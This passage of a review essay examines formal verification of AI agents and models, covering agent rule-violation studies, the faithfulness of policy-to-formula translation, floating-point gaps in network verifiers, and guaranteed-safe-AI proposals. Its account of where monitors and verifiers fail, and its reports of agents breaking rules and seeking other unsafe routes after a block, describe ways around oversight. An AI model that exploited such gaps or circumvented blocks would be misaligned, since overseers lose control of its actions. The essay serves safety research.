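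Xiao and colleagues replayed conversations in which Claude 3.7 had tried each τ²-Bench task four times. Depending on the domain, it succeeded on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, but in none of those tasks did it avoid breaking a rule. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in 97% to 99% of its successful conversations. Counting a breach of this rule the same as an unauthorised refund makes the total a poor measure of harm.

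The studies also used different checkers. Agent-C checks formulas with a solver and blocks any call that violates them, while the verifier-tax study used a language model as the judge. Another language-model judge, DynaGuard, also did poorly in the Agent-C retail tests with Qwen3-32B, where it raised compliance from 38% to 77% but cut success from 26% to 10%. Small models alone don't explain the bad results, since Qwen3-8B succeeded in 42% of retail tasks with Agent-C.

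Sah and colleagues therefore recommend a programmatic check that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain earlier in the session. Some newer rule languages can already express such conditions. FORGE records messages as well as tool calls, and Soteria has a rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the booking. Running Agent-C with such a rule and having the stricter auditor mark the results would test the disagreement directly.

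### How strong the evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues, from August 2026, rated the evidence in its 38 studies with GRADE, a scale medical researchers use to rate how far a finding can be trusted. Seven of the field's nine main claims got the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The reviewers judged 6 of the 38 studies to be at low risk of bias, 12 at high risk, and 14 at moderate risk, including the verifier-tax study and AgentSpec. The other six made no testable claim about verification.

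They also conclude that no approach yet combines soundness, completeness, scalability and faithful translation while preserving task success. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature enforcement method. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

The review has weaknesses. The reviewers did the search in ten days in May 2026 without registering a protocol in advance, and only one person screened the results. Three authors later screened the results of a repeated search and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the eight main search strings produced only 71 different records, and one of those strings named three systems that the reviewers already knew. The reviewers also didn't keep records of which papers they excluded after reading the full text, so nobody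 else can check those decisions. The search closed before Soteria appeared.

Their low ratings are still reasonable, given how much the results above depend on who wrote the rules and what counted as a violation. They are less careful about the verifier tax. They call it the most consequential empirical finding in the review, while acknowledging that it comes from a single study that nobody had independently replicated. They also attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. But the agents also invented identifiers when they worked alone, so the blocking can't have caused that.

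## Whether the formula means what the written rule means

A solver can apply a formula correctly to every request and still give wrong answers if the formula doesn't match the written rule. Suppose the online shop's policy contains the sentence "Customers may return unused items within 30 days for a full refund," and a language model translates it into a formula. The translation may count the 30 days from the order when the shop meant from the delivery, or it may leave out the word "unused".

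Sceptics argue that nobody can prove such a translation correct. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent because logic defines exactly when each is true, but an English sentence has no such definition. Someone could write a second formula to define what the sentence means, but nobody could prove that translation correct either. Dantas and colleagues add that verifying against a wrong formula gives false assurance, since a plan may be unsafe even when the verifier finds no violation. They think translation limits verification more than the power of the verifiers does.

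Supporters can accept all of this. They treat mistranslation as an engineering problem that tests can detect and better methods can make rarer. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) present one such test and warn that passing it doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many errors remain and whether the tests can detect the ones that matter.

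### Four sources of error

Some sentences have more than one reading. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the example of "positive", which people use for both $x > 0$ and $x \ge 0$. Another is "the red light is on until the blue light comes on", which leaves open whether the red light then goes off. The shop's "within 30 days" may or may not include day 30. This kind of ambiguity is fairly easy to fix once someone notices it, because there are only a few readings and the shop can pick one.

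A translator can also translate a sentence correctly but miss an exception on another page. Suppose page 1 of the policy rules out refunds after 30 days, but page 6 requires them for recalled items at any time. A formula based only on page 1 would deny a refund for a kettle recalled on day 50. Amrollahi and colleagues translate a Texas statute one rule at a time and acknowledge that a rule may suspend an obligation stated elsewhere.

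Words such as "fair" and "reasonable" are harder because there is no short list of readings to choose from. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. The people who wrote the rule may never have thought about toy cars, in which case a translator has no intention to recover. Likewise, if the shop promises refunds "within a reasonable time", three days is reasonable and a year is not, but the meaning of the words doesn't set the limit at 14 days rather than 15.

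Finally, the formal language may lack a word that the rule needs. If the shop's software records whether a customer opened the box but not whether they used the item, a translator may substitute "unopened" for "unused". Customers who only looked at their kettle would then get no refund. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models 90 goals to translate for planning software and told them to refuse any goal that the available vocabulary could not express. Each model still wrote a formula for between two and four of the 45 inexpressible goals. The models made many more such errors with an earlier prompt that didn't illustrate why a goal might be inexpressible.

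### Deciding whether a condition holds

A correct formula gives the right result only if its inputs are correct. Suppose an item qualifies for a refund if $u \wedge d \le 30$, where $u$ means that the item is unused and $d$ is the number of days since delivery. The shop can read $d$ from its database, but someone or something has to decide whether $u$ is true of a particular kettle, perhaps from a photo and a message such as "I only boiled it once to see if it worked". Researchers call this *grounding* the predicate. Similarly, a car that must stop for pedestrians has to determine from camera images whether a pedestrian is there.

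Suppose a language model reads the messages and wrongly classifies 2% of used items as unused. The shop then refunds about 2% of the used items that come back in time, and the solver reports no violations because its inputs list those items as unused. Testing the translation can't reveal this error, because it only compares the formula with the written rule and doesn't check whether the items were classified correctly.

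*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that translates sentences about who may see or change which records into a format from the US standards institute NIST. The system can record a condition such as "after registration closes", but neither it nor NIST's enforcement software checks whether registration has closed. The first export therefore granted conditional permissions at all times, which gave too much access for 98 of 715 permissions. A stricter export denies those permissions and leaves the conditions for another program to check.

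*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) proposes training models to follow policies written as code. The code can't process free text, so a language model first converts each output into structured facts. Ball reports that the accuracy of this step rose from 72% with GPT-3.5 to 96% with the best models of 2025, but the policy code can't detect the remaining errors.

### A round trip through Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues test a language model's translation of a written rule into a formula. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule. A third call translates that English into a second formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a language model judges which step went wrong. The system redoes that step and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

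The researchers applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. Each domain had a fixed vocabulary, which they wrote with a language model's help. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent:

| Rules | Translator | Judge | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
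| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

Some of the 26 rules that no repair method fixed needed a term that the vocabulary lacked. Others contained an exception, which the model restated as a positive requirement when translating back into English and then encoded with the opposite meaning. Nested conditions and numerical limits that depend on another quantity also caused failures.

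These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, which is different from agreement with the statute. Suppose the first translation of the shop's rule drops the word "unused". Write $q$ for "the item qualifies for a refund":

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Written rule | An item qualifies if it is unused and comes back within 30 days. |
| First formula | $q \Leftrightarrow d \le 30$ |
| Back into English | An item qualifies if it comes back within 30 days. |
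| Second formula | $q \Leftrightarrow d \le 30$ |

The formulas match, so the translation passes, and a customer who used a kettle every day for four weeks gets a full refund. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The later steps use only the first formula, so they cannot restore the word missing from it.

More generally, let $T_2$ be the translation back into English and $T_3$ the translation into the second formula. If both preserve meaning perfectly, then

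$$T_3(T_2(y)) \equiv y$$

for every first formula $y$, including one that has nothing to do with the written rule. The round trip can expose a bad first translation only if a later step also goes wrong, perhaps because the formula is hard to put into English. As language models get better at the later steps, the test will therefore catch fewer errors in the first.

The gains from repair are also hard to interpret. When Claude judged its own translations, 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules placed the error in the last step. Redoing that step changes only the second formula, which exists for comparison, and not the first, which a user would keep.

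Still, passing the test is some evidence that a formula is faithful. The researchers used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their repair experiments combined, the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed, though it is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also read 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the statute, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed, and the other four had only minor errors. Most of the failures in this sample were therefore false alarms about the first formula. With so few formulas and only one reader, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

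### Comparing the translation with its source

A more direct test compares the back-translation with the original sentence, which could reveal that "unused" is missing. In Habib and colleagues' system, a program uses a fixed template to turn each extracted access rule into English, and a language model then judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simple checks test for other signs of a misreading without a language model. A human reviews whatever either method flags.

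The researchers tested the system on 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. Without knowing which method had produced each translation, they judged 95.7% to be faithful. That figure includes translations with minor problems, such as a name that is slightly too general, and 77.0% had no problem. The checks flagged 26 of the 31 sentences with real errors, while sending 75 sentences (10.5%) to human review.

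However, the translations dropped a condition in four of the 31 cases, and the checks missed three of them. These rules look right because they stay close to the original wording. Habib and colleagues also planted 650 errors in existing access rules, such as a wrong person, a wrong action or a permission turned into a prohibition. The language-model judge found 94.6% of them, but none was a missing condition, so this figure doesn't measure how well the judge detects omissions.

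The judge was the same model that had translated the sentences, so it might have missed errors for the same reasons it made them. Adding a judge from another model family reduced missed errors from five to four.

### Testing the candidates and asking the author

Liu and colleagues combine several tests in a system called Monty, which translates English statements about Java code into formulas. A language model first writes five candidate formulas. Monty then uses *fuzzing* (running the code on many automatically generated inputs) to check which candidates the code satisfies. A language model also describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the original statement clause by clause. Missing or added clauses lower a candidate's score.

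Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. If both score well enough, Monty looks for a concrete case on which they differ and asks the user about it, a technique called *active learning*. For the shop, the candidates might be $d \le 30$ and $d < 30$, and the user would be asked whether a kettle returned on day 30 qualifies. An employee can answer that without reading any logic. But because Monty asks only about differences between the two candidates, it never asks whether a used kettle qualifies if both omit "unused".

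Fuzzing is also limited because it shows only whether the code satisfies a formula. If the code may contain mistakes, that result is no evidence of what the author meant, so Monty keeps a candidate of each kind.

The researchers tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, the first formula from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was correct 75.0% of the time. When Monty returned a formula, it was correct 91.6% of the time. But Monty correctly translated only 75.7% of all 416 statements, so most of the gain came from withholding doubtful answers. That is still useful for a hard constraint, because a person can handle the statements Monty doesn't translate.

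Stronger models leave less room for improvement. On a subset of 96 statements, Monty raised the figure from 88.5% to 95.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% with Claude Opus 4.8.

The results were much worse for 66 statements that were deliberately false or misleading. With another open model, GPT-oss, 54.5% of the first formulas were correct, compared with 61.3% of those Monty returned. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write formulas that look true of the code. That is a serious problem for anyone using a specification to catch code that breaks the rules.

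There is little evidence yet on how well asking the user works. With GPT-oss, only 15 of the 541 statements led to a question with at least one correct option, and Monty then chose correctly in 13. The "user" was a program that already knew the right formula, whereas a real employee may never have thought about day 30. Another language model wrote most of the English statements from known formulas, so they were probably clearer than a typical company policy.

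### Where the figure of 24.8% comes from

To support their case, Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, are semantically correct on one benchmark. The two ends of this range are single results from one paper, *Planetarium*, which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues published in July 2024. GPT-4o got 24.8% right without any task-specific training, and Gemma 2 27B, the best model Zuo and colleagues trained for the task, got 34.2%.

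The models had to translate descriptions of complete planning problems, including the starting state and the goal, in three simple domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles). An algorithm checked whether each translation was equivalent to a reference version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. The study is good evidence that a translation can have valid syntax and describe a solvable problem but still be wrong.

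This study is weak evidence about how often a current model would mistranslate a refund policy. The models it tested date from 2024, and the texts described puzzles rather than rules. Many of the errors came from models adding object types to domains that don't use them, apparently because of patterns in their training data. This mistake has little to do with misunderstanding English, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored it.

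Later results are mixed. In Balyo and colleagues' test, six models from 2025 answered 92% to 96% of the 90 items correctly. That task was easier, because the models had to translate only the goal and the correct response to half of the items was to refuse. The researchers work for a planning-software company, and its employees wrote the goals.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, describe a system that accepts a translation only if a planner can solve the resulting problem and a language model approves it. The share of translations accepted can still differ greatly from the share that match the reference. They report the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, especially for problems that involve time or numbers.

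An output that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, though, because a text can have several correct translations. In Habib and colleagues' study, only 44.5% of the outputs matched the reference exactly, but 95.7% of them were faithful to the sentences they translated. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and how the outputs were marked.

### When a model applies the written rule itself

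Many systems never translate the written rule into a formula. A shop, for example, may give a language model its policy in English and let the model interpret it for each request. Even if someone translated the policy perfectly and proved that it never permits an overpayment, the proof would be no evidence that the model complies. The model doesn't run the formula, so it might still overpay.

Two models can also interpret the same text differently. Ball reports that models agreed on 67% of their critiques when they applied general written principles to an output, compared with 99.7% for policies written as code. The figures come from a single-author company preprint, and the gap is unsurprising, since running code requires no interpretation.

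The Texas study prompted the judge to examine the three translation steps in order and name the first that had gone wrong. When judging GPT-5.2's translations of traffic rules, GPT-5.2 named the first step in 83% of its diagnoses, while Claude Opus 4.6 named it in 48%. (Both started from the same translations, but later repair rounds differed.) The researchers then reworded the prompt so that the judge considered all three steps together. The share of GPT-5.2's first-round diagnoses that named the first step fell from 84% to 9%. A few lines of instructions produced these different results, so a policy of several pages probably can too.

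Some useful checks remain possible when a model applies the rule from text:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translate part of the policy and run a solver | Whether those formulas contradict each other or permit a forbidden payment | Whether the model follows them |
| Have people mark a sample of decisions | An estimate of how often the model breaks the policy on similar requests | Unusual or hostile requests, and other models or prompts |
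| Run a program on each output | Whether this refund breaks a formal limit, such as the price cap | Requirements that have no formula |

The estimate from marked decisions depends on the markers recognising violations, which is a reasonable assumption for the price cap but much less so for fairness.

Current verifiers cannot produce a proof that covers every possible conversation. A rule that contains a word like "reasonable" could not be verified even for a small model, because there is no formal property to prove until someone defines the word.

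### Settling the meaning first

Supporters reply that this is a reason to formalize rules. A programmer who has to write $d \le 30$ or $d < 30$ can't leave day 30 undecided, so someone with authority over the policy has to settle it. The choice is then public, and every customer gets the same treatment.

Ball offers some evidence that people agree more when they are asked more specific questions. Five people assessed 500 model outputs, and Ball measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.42 when they were asked "Is this good medical advice?" and 0.73 when they were asked whether the output recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons not to take them. It was 0.98 when they ran a policy written as code and reported its result.

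The last figure mostly shows that five people can read the same program's output. The rise to 0.73 is more interesting, but the question had also changed. Advice can recommend only approved drugs, mention every warning and still be bad for the patient. A hospital may decide that the narrower requirement is good enough, but that is a medical policy decision, and high agreement can't justify it.

Software can help put such decisions to the right person. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns an English description of, say, a controller into a formal model. Users can correct the variables and actions it extracts. They also list the properties they care about and whether they expect each one to hold. If a verifier's result differs from the user's expectation, the system revises the formal model, for up to five rounds. This can correct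 a mistranslation, but if the real controller has a flaw the user doesn't expect, the revision may remove the flaw from the formal model and leave it in the controller.

The answer also depends on who decides what the rule means. A language model can reword an ambiguous requirement, as in Hall and Eiers's audit of the hemodialysis machine, but only the designers can say whether the new wording is what they meant. A programmer who decides that the fairness rule means equal approval rates has made a policy choice that belongs to the shop's management. Someone who formalizes a Texas statute has even less freedom, since they can't amend the law and a court may later read it differently.

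Settling everything in advance also has a drawback. Hart argued that lawmakers leave some terms open partly because they can't foresee every case. If the shop replaces "a reasonable time" with 14 days, a refund delayed until day 15 by a bank failure becomes a violation, though most customers would probably think the delay reasonable.

The shop could instead formalize only the clear cases. It might define up to 7 days as reasonable and more than 30 days as unreasonable, and send complaints about anything in between to a manager. A verifier could then prove that the software never decides those complaints. The proof would not cover the manager's decisions, but the shop would know exactly which part of its promise it does cover.

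## Whether a proof holds for the deployed system and the world around it

Suppose the online shop has settled what its rules mean, and a verifier has proved that its refund network respects the price cap. The proof is about a function that calculates with exact numbers, but refunds are issued by a program that runs on particular chips and is connected to a database and a payment system. The proof protects the shop only if the program behaves like the function and the world matches the environment model.

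### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a customer bought three items for $0.10, $0.20 and $0.30. Standard 64-bit arithmetic gives

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

A program that adds up the refund in the first order and the price in the second will find that the refund breaks the price cap. The excess is harmless here, but the order matters much more when large numbers cancel:

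$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The format has room for only 53 significant binary digits, so the 1 disappears when the computer adds it to $2^{53}$.

Running a neural network mostly means computing long sums, in an order the designer often doesn't control. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute this to parallel processors splitting up the work, software libraries choosing algorithms to suit the current load, and some systems merging layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that verifiers read, doesn't record the order of operations. The same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

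Rounding can also make a property proved in exact arithmetic fail in the program. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of ReLU, is monotonic in exact arithmetic, meaning that its value never falls as $x$ rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes falls. The rounded denominator rises in small jumps, and the result can drop slightly at a jump.

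In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues (2025) tested whether verifiers' guarantees hold for deployed networks. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output the network could produce where it is deployed. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound, and each certified at least two test networks that could behave differently once deployed. The researchers designed these networks to expose the problem, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary network would fail. The result matters most to buyers who rely on a certificate because they don't trust the supplier.

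### Making the proof match the program

One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, as a bank does with cents. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. Many networks already run on 8-bit integers. But converting a network to integers changes its outputs slightly, so the proof has to cover the converted version. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN are designed for real-number arithmetic, and verifying integer networks usually requires other methods, such as integer programming.

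Alternatively, the designer can fix the hardware, the software version and the order of every operation, and have the verifier follow the same steps with the same rounding. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would be impractical, but they don't propose such a verifier. *TAO* (2025) notes that software libraries with reproducible results run more slowly and take more engineering effort. The designer could instead verify the code that actually runs, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the size and complexity of neural-network code make it hard for existing software verifiers to handle.

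A safety margin can help when rounding errors are small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total $1,000 is off by at most about six cents, whatever the order of addition. If that sum were the only source of error, a proof that the refund stays seven cents below the price would be enough. In a deep network, however, later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones, so the margin needed may be too large to be useful.

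The shop can enforce the price cap much more easily by using whole cents when it applies the run-time limit described earlier. Rounding inside the network then can't cause an overpayment. Rounding is a more serious problem for properties that no simple check can enforce afterwards, such as the stability of a drone.

If verifiers start producing proofs, as the organisers of the verification contest hope, the program that checks those proofs will need sound arithmetic too. The proof checker in Marabou, another network verifier, uses floating-point numbers. Researchers have written a version that uses exact arithmetic, but it is slower.

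The software around the network can also invalidate a guarantee. Suppose the network receives prices in thousands of dollars and returns refunds in the same unit, and a verifier has proved that its output never exceeds the price it receives. Someone then changes the input code to divide prices by 100 instead of 1,000. A $60 kettle now enters as 0.6, and the network returns 0.6, which is still consistent with the proof. The payment code multiplies this by 1,000 and refunds $600.

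Cordeiro and colleagues therefore split the job into three proofs. The first shows that the network has its property, the second that the network together with its conversions has the property people care about, and the third that the surrounding program then behaves correctly. The conversions also cause false alarms. The shop encodes the identity check as 1 or 0, but verifiers often allow every value in between because checking each case separately takes a lot of computation. They can then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value no customer can have.

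### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover AI's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose the most ambitious version in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that it is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, which they expect to eventually surpass the best humans.

They argue that a more capable AI, or a criminal using one, may find a flaw that testers missed, but that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. A proof checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, can be written in only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore keep control of the specification and let an AI they don't trust write both the program and its proof, as long as they trust the checker.

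Hardware would then enforce the result. Graphics processors would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without one. Anyone trying to use AI to make and release a virus would face such a barrier at every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. But the theorem guarantees only that the axioms allow a violation, so the argument needs axioms that model the environment accurately. A safe system may lack a proof because the axioms allow events that can't really happen, and a system with a proof may still be unsafe if the axioms omit something that can.

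Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines an environment model (their "world model"), a specification and a verifier whose guarantee others can audit. When certainty isn't possible, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. For example, suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, one based on cameras and one on lasers, and each misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million cases. Fog might make both fail at once, so the environment model has to include it.

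They grade environment models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is level 1. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are level 4. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The price cap comes close to level 5.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring safety in every case. A shield can treat the wind the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors to watch for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

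Proponents of this kind of verification have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Second, an AI that was dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

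The last reply is right and is a good reason to write the assumptions down. The second reply is weaker because an attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier's must cover every way the system could cause harm.

### The Mars lander and the limits of models

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names Andrew Dickson's critique as one of the two most substantive. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines.

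For the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out internal faults in the lander's software. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would be well worthwhile, but it would only reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

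Modelling living things is much harder. Dickson concludes that proving a new virus can't harm people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Even a perfect simulator would need accurate starting data. In a project reported in 2024, researchers at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors in the map. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so researchers would have to infer them from observations.

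Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme described below, objects that Dickson misrepresents the proposal as promising zero failures, when it only requires a limit on the probability of harm. This correction is fair, and such a limit is easier to prove. But a trustworthy limit of 1% still requires a model of what the virus does in the body.

Proving that a chatbot's message won't lead someone to cause harm requires an assumption about how people react to messages. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone could produce a description of human psychology that allows for every possible reaction. It is safe to assume that a person who reads the message might do anything, but that assumption makes the proof impossible. A tighter assumption would allow a proof, but then someone has to show that people really behave that way.

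Dickson also doubts that outsiders could easily use these proofs. A buyer may have a valid proof about a synthesis machine but no way to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the design and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the hardware. Supporters recognise this problem and suggest cryptographic methods and supply chain checks as starting points.

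### Narrower properties need less of the world

Supporters reply that many useful guarantees don't require a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples machines that nobody can log into without the correct credentials, synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

The two kinds of guarantee for a DNA synthesizer are very different:

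| Guarantee | What the proof needs |
|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence on this list | The list, the control software and a model of the machine |
| The machine never makes anything that could harm people | All of that, plus a model of how any sequence could affect people |

Proving the narrower property involves comparing sequences of letters, which ordinary software verification can handle easily. But experts still have to write the list, and it can't include a dangerous sequence that nobody has identified.

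Dickson's criticism is therefore unfair to the narrower proposal, but it applies to other parts of the same paper. One of the paper's worked examples is an AI that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, with the relationship between molecular structure and disease as its environment model. Others include household robots that ensure no harm comes to humans and an AI that stabilises the climate.

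Access control is the supporters' best case. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to write a specification that forbids access without valid credentials. The verified system would still admit a thief with a stolen password, just as the shop's identity rule would. There is also good practical evidence for verified software. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood the attacks.

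Such proofs still depend on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on. They want proofs to cover the chips, sensors and memory too, including mechanisms that erase secret keys when someone tampers with the device. That would close some gaps, but the proof would then depend on a model of every physical attack that matters.

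### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon write proofs about software much faster and better than people could. They noted that a system from Meta had already proved 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but not that it would soon help with the rest of the work. Dickson expected major AI support for verification against serious AI threats only with superintelligence, if at all.

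Proofs have since become much cheaper. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics and proofs about software. The proved telecom checkers in *interwhen*, for example, cost about $2.

These results suggest the forecast is too pessimistic about software, where the specification and the model can be fairly simple. They don't show whether it is right about viruses or human behaviour, because a Lean proof can be correct even if its axioms describe a cell inaccurately.

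Faster proving saves the most time on projects where proving is most of the work. Suppose a verified login system takes 10 weeks to specify and model and 90 weeks to prove. If proving took no time, the total would fall from 100 weeks to 10. For a project that takes 90 weeks to model and 10 to prove, the total would fall only to 90. Modelling the general safety of a DNA synthesizer might take decades, so faster proving would hardly shorten the project.

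AI can reduce the other work too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates give different results. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also predicts that AI will make specifications easier to write, although very large projects and organisational inertia may remain obstacles for some time. But someone with authority still has to approve the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes sound models of physical laws as still challenging to construct.

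A machine can check a million-line proof, but a person has to understand the specification to judge the proof's value. Nora Ammann, in the 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Making proofs easier to produce therefore creates more work for the people who review specifications.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

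Ammann directs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up to develop these ideas. David Dalrymple, the guaranteed safe AI paper's first author, designed the programme and is now its technical adviser. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

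In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team to develop AI for the Safeguarded AI programme no longer seemed worth funding, because the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million for that work into tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs.

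It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

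ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and has not said that modelling the physical world is too hard. It still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, so the claim that guarantees can extend to complex physical settings will be tested less than the programme's founders planned.

The new focus is also where the two sides come closest to agreeing. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks most of the plan is too early-stage to help soon, but sees real value in using AI to improve software security.

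### Statistical guarantees

When no adequate model exists, past performance can still support a guarantee. *Conformal prediction* uses a system's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Suppose the shop's model estimates the right refund for damaged goods, and experienced employees have worked out the right refund in 99 past cases that the model never saw in training. The shop lists the model's 99 errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is $8. In the next case, the employees' figure will be within $8 of the model's estimate with a probability of at least 90%.

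The reasoning is short. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ past cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the shop uses the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

This works for any model, including a large language model that no verifier can analyse.

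However, the 90% is an average over all requests, and the rate can be much lower for some types of request. Suppose five-sixths of the requests concern kettles and the rest concern laptops. If 98% of the kettle requests but only 50% of the laptop requests fall within the margin, the average is still 90%.

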